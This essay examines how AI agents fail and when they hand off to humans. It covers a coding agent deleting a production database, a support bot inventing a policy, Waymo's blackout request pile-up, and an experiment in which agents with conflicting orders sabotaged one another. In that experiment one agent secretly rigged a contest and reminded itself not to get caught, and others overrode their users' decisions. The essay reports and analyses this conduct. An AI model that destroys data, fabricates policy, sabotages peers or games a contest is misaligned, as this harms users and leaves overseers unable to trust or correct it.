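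Crane writes that he told Railway's chief executive about the deletion within ten minutes and got a reply, but still had no answer on that point more than 30 hours later. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that the chief executive later said his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Neither account explains why the data wasn't restored sooner.

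With a 48-hour delay in place, the agent could have made the same decision and Crane would have lost only a few minutes. The size of the damage is therefore a poor measure of how bad the decision was.

Similar incidents happened before and after this one. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that in July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. A better model evidently did not remove the problem. A year later, the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, as Antipov (2026) reported for a Russian security site in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. There, too, the agent had unrestricted rights, and backups saved only part of the data.

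### Support agents that didn't pass the customer on

Cursor's own customer service made the news in April 2025, a year before the PocketOS incident. Some users had found that switching devices logged them out. One who wrote to the support address got a reply from "Sam", saying this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, Sam described the limit of one device per subscription as "a core security feature". Fortune reported that Sam was an AI agent and had made up the policy. A co-founder of the company publicly denied that the policy existed, but some users had reportedly cancelled their subscriptions by then.

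The customer asked why the logouts were happening. An agent that didn't know could have passed the question to an engineer, who could look for the cause, so it needed to hand off mainly for information. Announcing a policy also requires authority, which a support agent doesn't have. Telling Sam to escalate when unsure might not have helped, since an agent that invents an explanation may be quite confident in it. If nobody was reading the support emails, even an agent that realized it didn't know the answer might have had no one to ask, and that part of the failure would be the company's.

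In other cases a human is available, but the agent doesn't hand the customer over. China Daily describes a woman who wanted to move her broadband connection to a new home. The telecom company's chatbot misunderstood her and kept sending preset replies instead of transferring her. When she reached a person, the matter took three minutes. This is a rare report in which a human then handled the same request, so it gives some reason to think an earlier handoff would have been better. However, customers whose chatbot solved the problem have little reason to post about it.

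In a third case, it is hard to tell whether the agent was at fault at all. In spring 2026, attackers used Instagram's AI-assisted account recovery system to take over accounts. The system sent password reset links to unverified email addresses, and the attacks went on for nearly seven weeks, according to The Decoder. Instagram's owner, Meta, reported that 20,225 people were affected in its filing with the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*.

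Changing how someone gets into an account requires the owner's permission, so the agent should have refused or passed the case on unless it could establish who was asking. But *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (Devitt, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyer blamed a bug and wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". If a faulty check elsewhere had cleared an address, more caution by the agent might have made no difference. Meta has an obvious interest in this explanation, and its own *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general places the vulnerability in the AI-assisted system.

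### Cars that all asked at once

Handing off too much seldom makes the news, because it usually causes only a queue. One exception involved Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. The taxis face the same choice as a language model calling tools, whether to carry on or ask a person (in their case a remote worker), although they aren't agents in that sense.

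Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars can also ask a human to confirm that it's safe to go. In a statement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation. The requests piled up, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion. Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, and Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, points out that remote helpers may struggle to clear that kind of jam if they handle each car separately.

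The cars handed off for reasons of ability, requesting a second judgment on something they could often manage alone. On an ordinary day that may well be sensible, because a mistake at a junction can injure someone. But in the blackout, every car met the same difficulty at the same time, and each request slowed the others. Under the earlier formula for a supervisor who may not reply, asking becomes less worthwhile as the chance of a timely answer falls. A car that considers only its own junction can't account for the delay its request causes other cars.

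Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. Waymo still changed the software so that cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Whether that was an improvement depends on how often the remote workers' answers had stopped a car from making a mistake. Collisions prevented this way are much harder to notice than traffic jams.

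### What can be learned from a single case

A single incident can prove that a failure is possible. When Crane first told Railway's chief executive about the deletion, the executive replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." A detailed report also shows how the failure happened and where someone could have stopped it. At PocketOS, those points included the agent's decision, the token, the immediate deletion and the backups.

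You can't calculate a failure rate from incident reports, however many there are. Suppose one coding tool deletes five databases in ten million sessions, and another deletes one in ten thousand. The first will get five times as many headlines, but the second is 200 times as likely to delete a database in any given session. The reports also leave out every agent that ran into a credential problem and stopped to ask, and every agent that deleted the wrong thing where it didn't matter.

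Collections of incidents have this weakness too, and they can add mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an entry in an international incident monitor, with an AI-written summary. It lists "significant data loss", although Railway later recovered the data. It also attributes the deletion to a misunderstanding of the task, whereas Crane describes an agent that understood its task and met an obstacle. Much of the press coverage repeats Crane's single post, so a dozen articles about PocketOS provide little more evidence than one.

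The reports also don't show whether a person would have done better. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* asserts that a human support worker would have verified the caller's identity. Perhaps most would, but attackers deceive human support staff too, and nobody tried the same requests on both the chatbot and human staff. Abdelwahab similarly claims that a person who realizes they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. He may be right, but he offers no comparison to support this.

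### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Researchers can get the missing count by recreating the situation many times in an experiment. Anthropic did this in August 2026 with a conflict based on behavior it had seen in real use. A program ran on a shared machine, and three copies of the same Claude model each had orders to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew about the others at the start. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

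The three agents couldn't all succeed, however skilled they were. None of them knew that someone had given the others contradictory orders, and none had the authority to decide which order to follow. The sensible step was to stop and tell a human. Instead, agents of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's access and disguised their own work.

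Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or the conflict never ended. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (the model in the PocketOS incident) ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologized, removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

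The 98% figure covers only how the episodes ended. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action faster. On a real system, an hour of sabotage could do a lot of damage before any truce. One Mythos Preview agent noted that cutting off the others' access might harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against letting the conflict go on forever. It evidently saw what was at stake, yet it was still considering settling the matter itself.

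Anthropic designed the situation to produce conflict, so these rates don't indicate how often agents fight in ordinary work. The experiment also had no human teams for comparison. It does show that the failure isn't rare for the older models in that situation, which a single report of a deleted database couldn't show.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents called a truce by agreeing to hold a contest and keep whichever version ran fastest. The agent writing in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor its own version, and it warned itself in its reasoning not to get caught. The losers conceded gracefully and abandoned what their users had asked for. This was far better than sabotage, and the fastest version may have been the right choice, but the agents made a decision that belonged to the people who gave the instructions.
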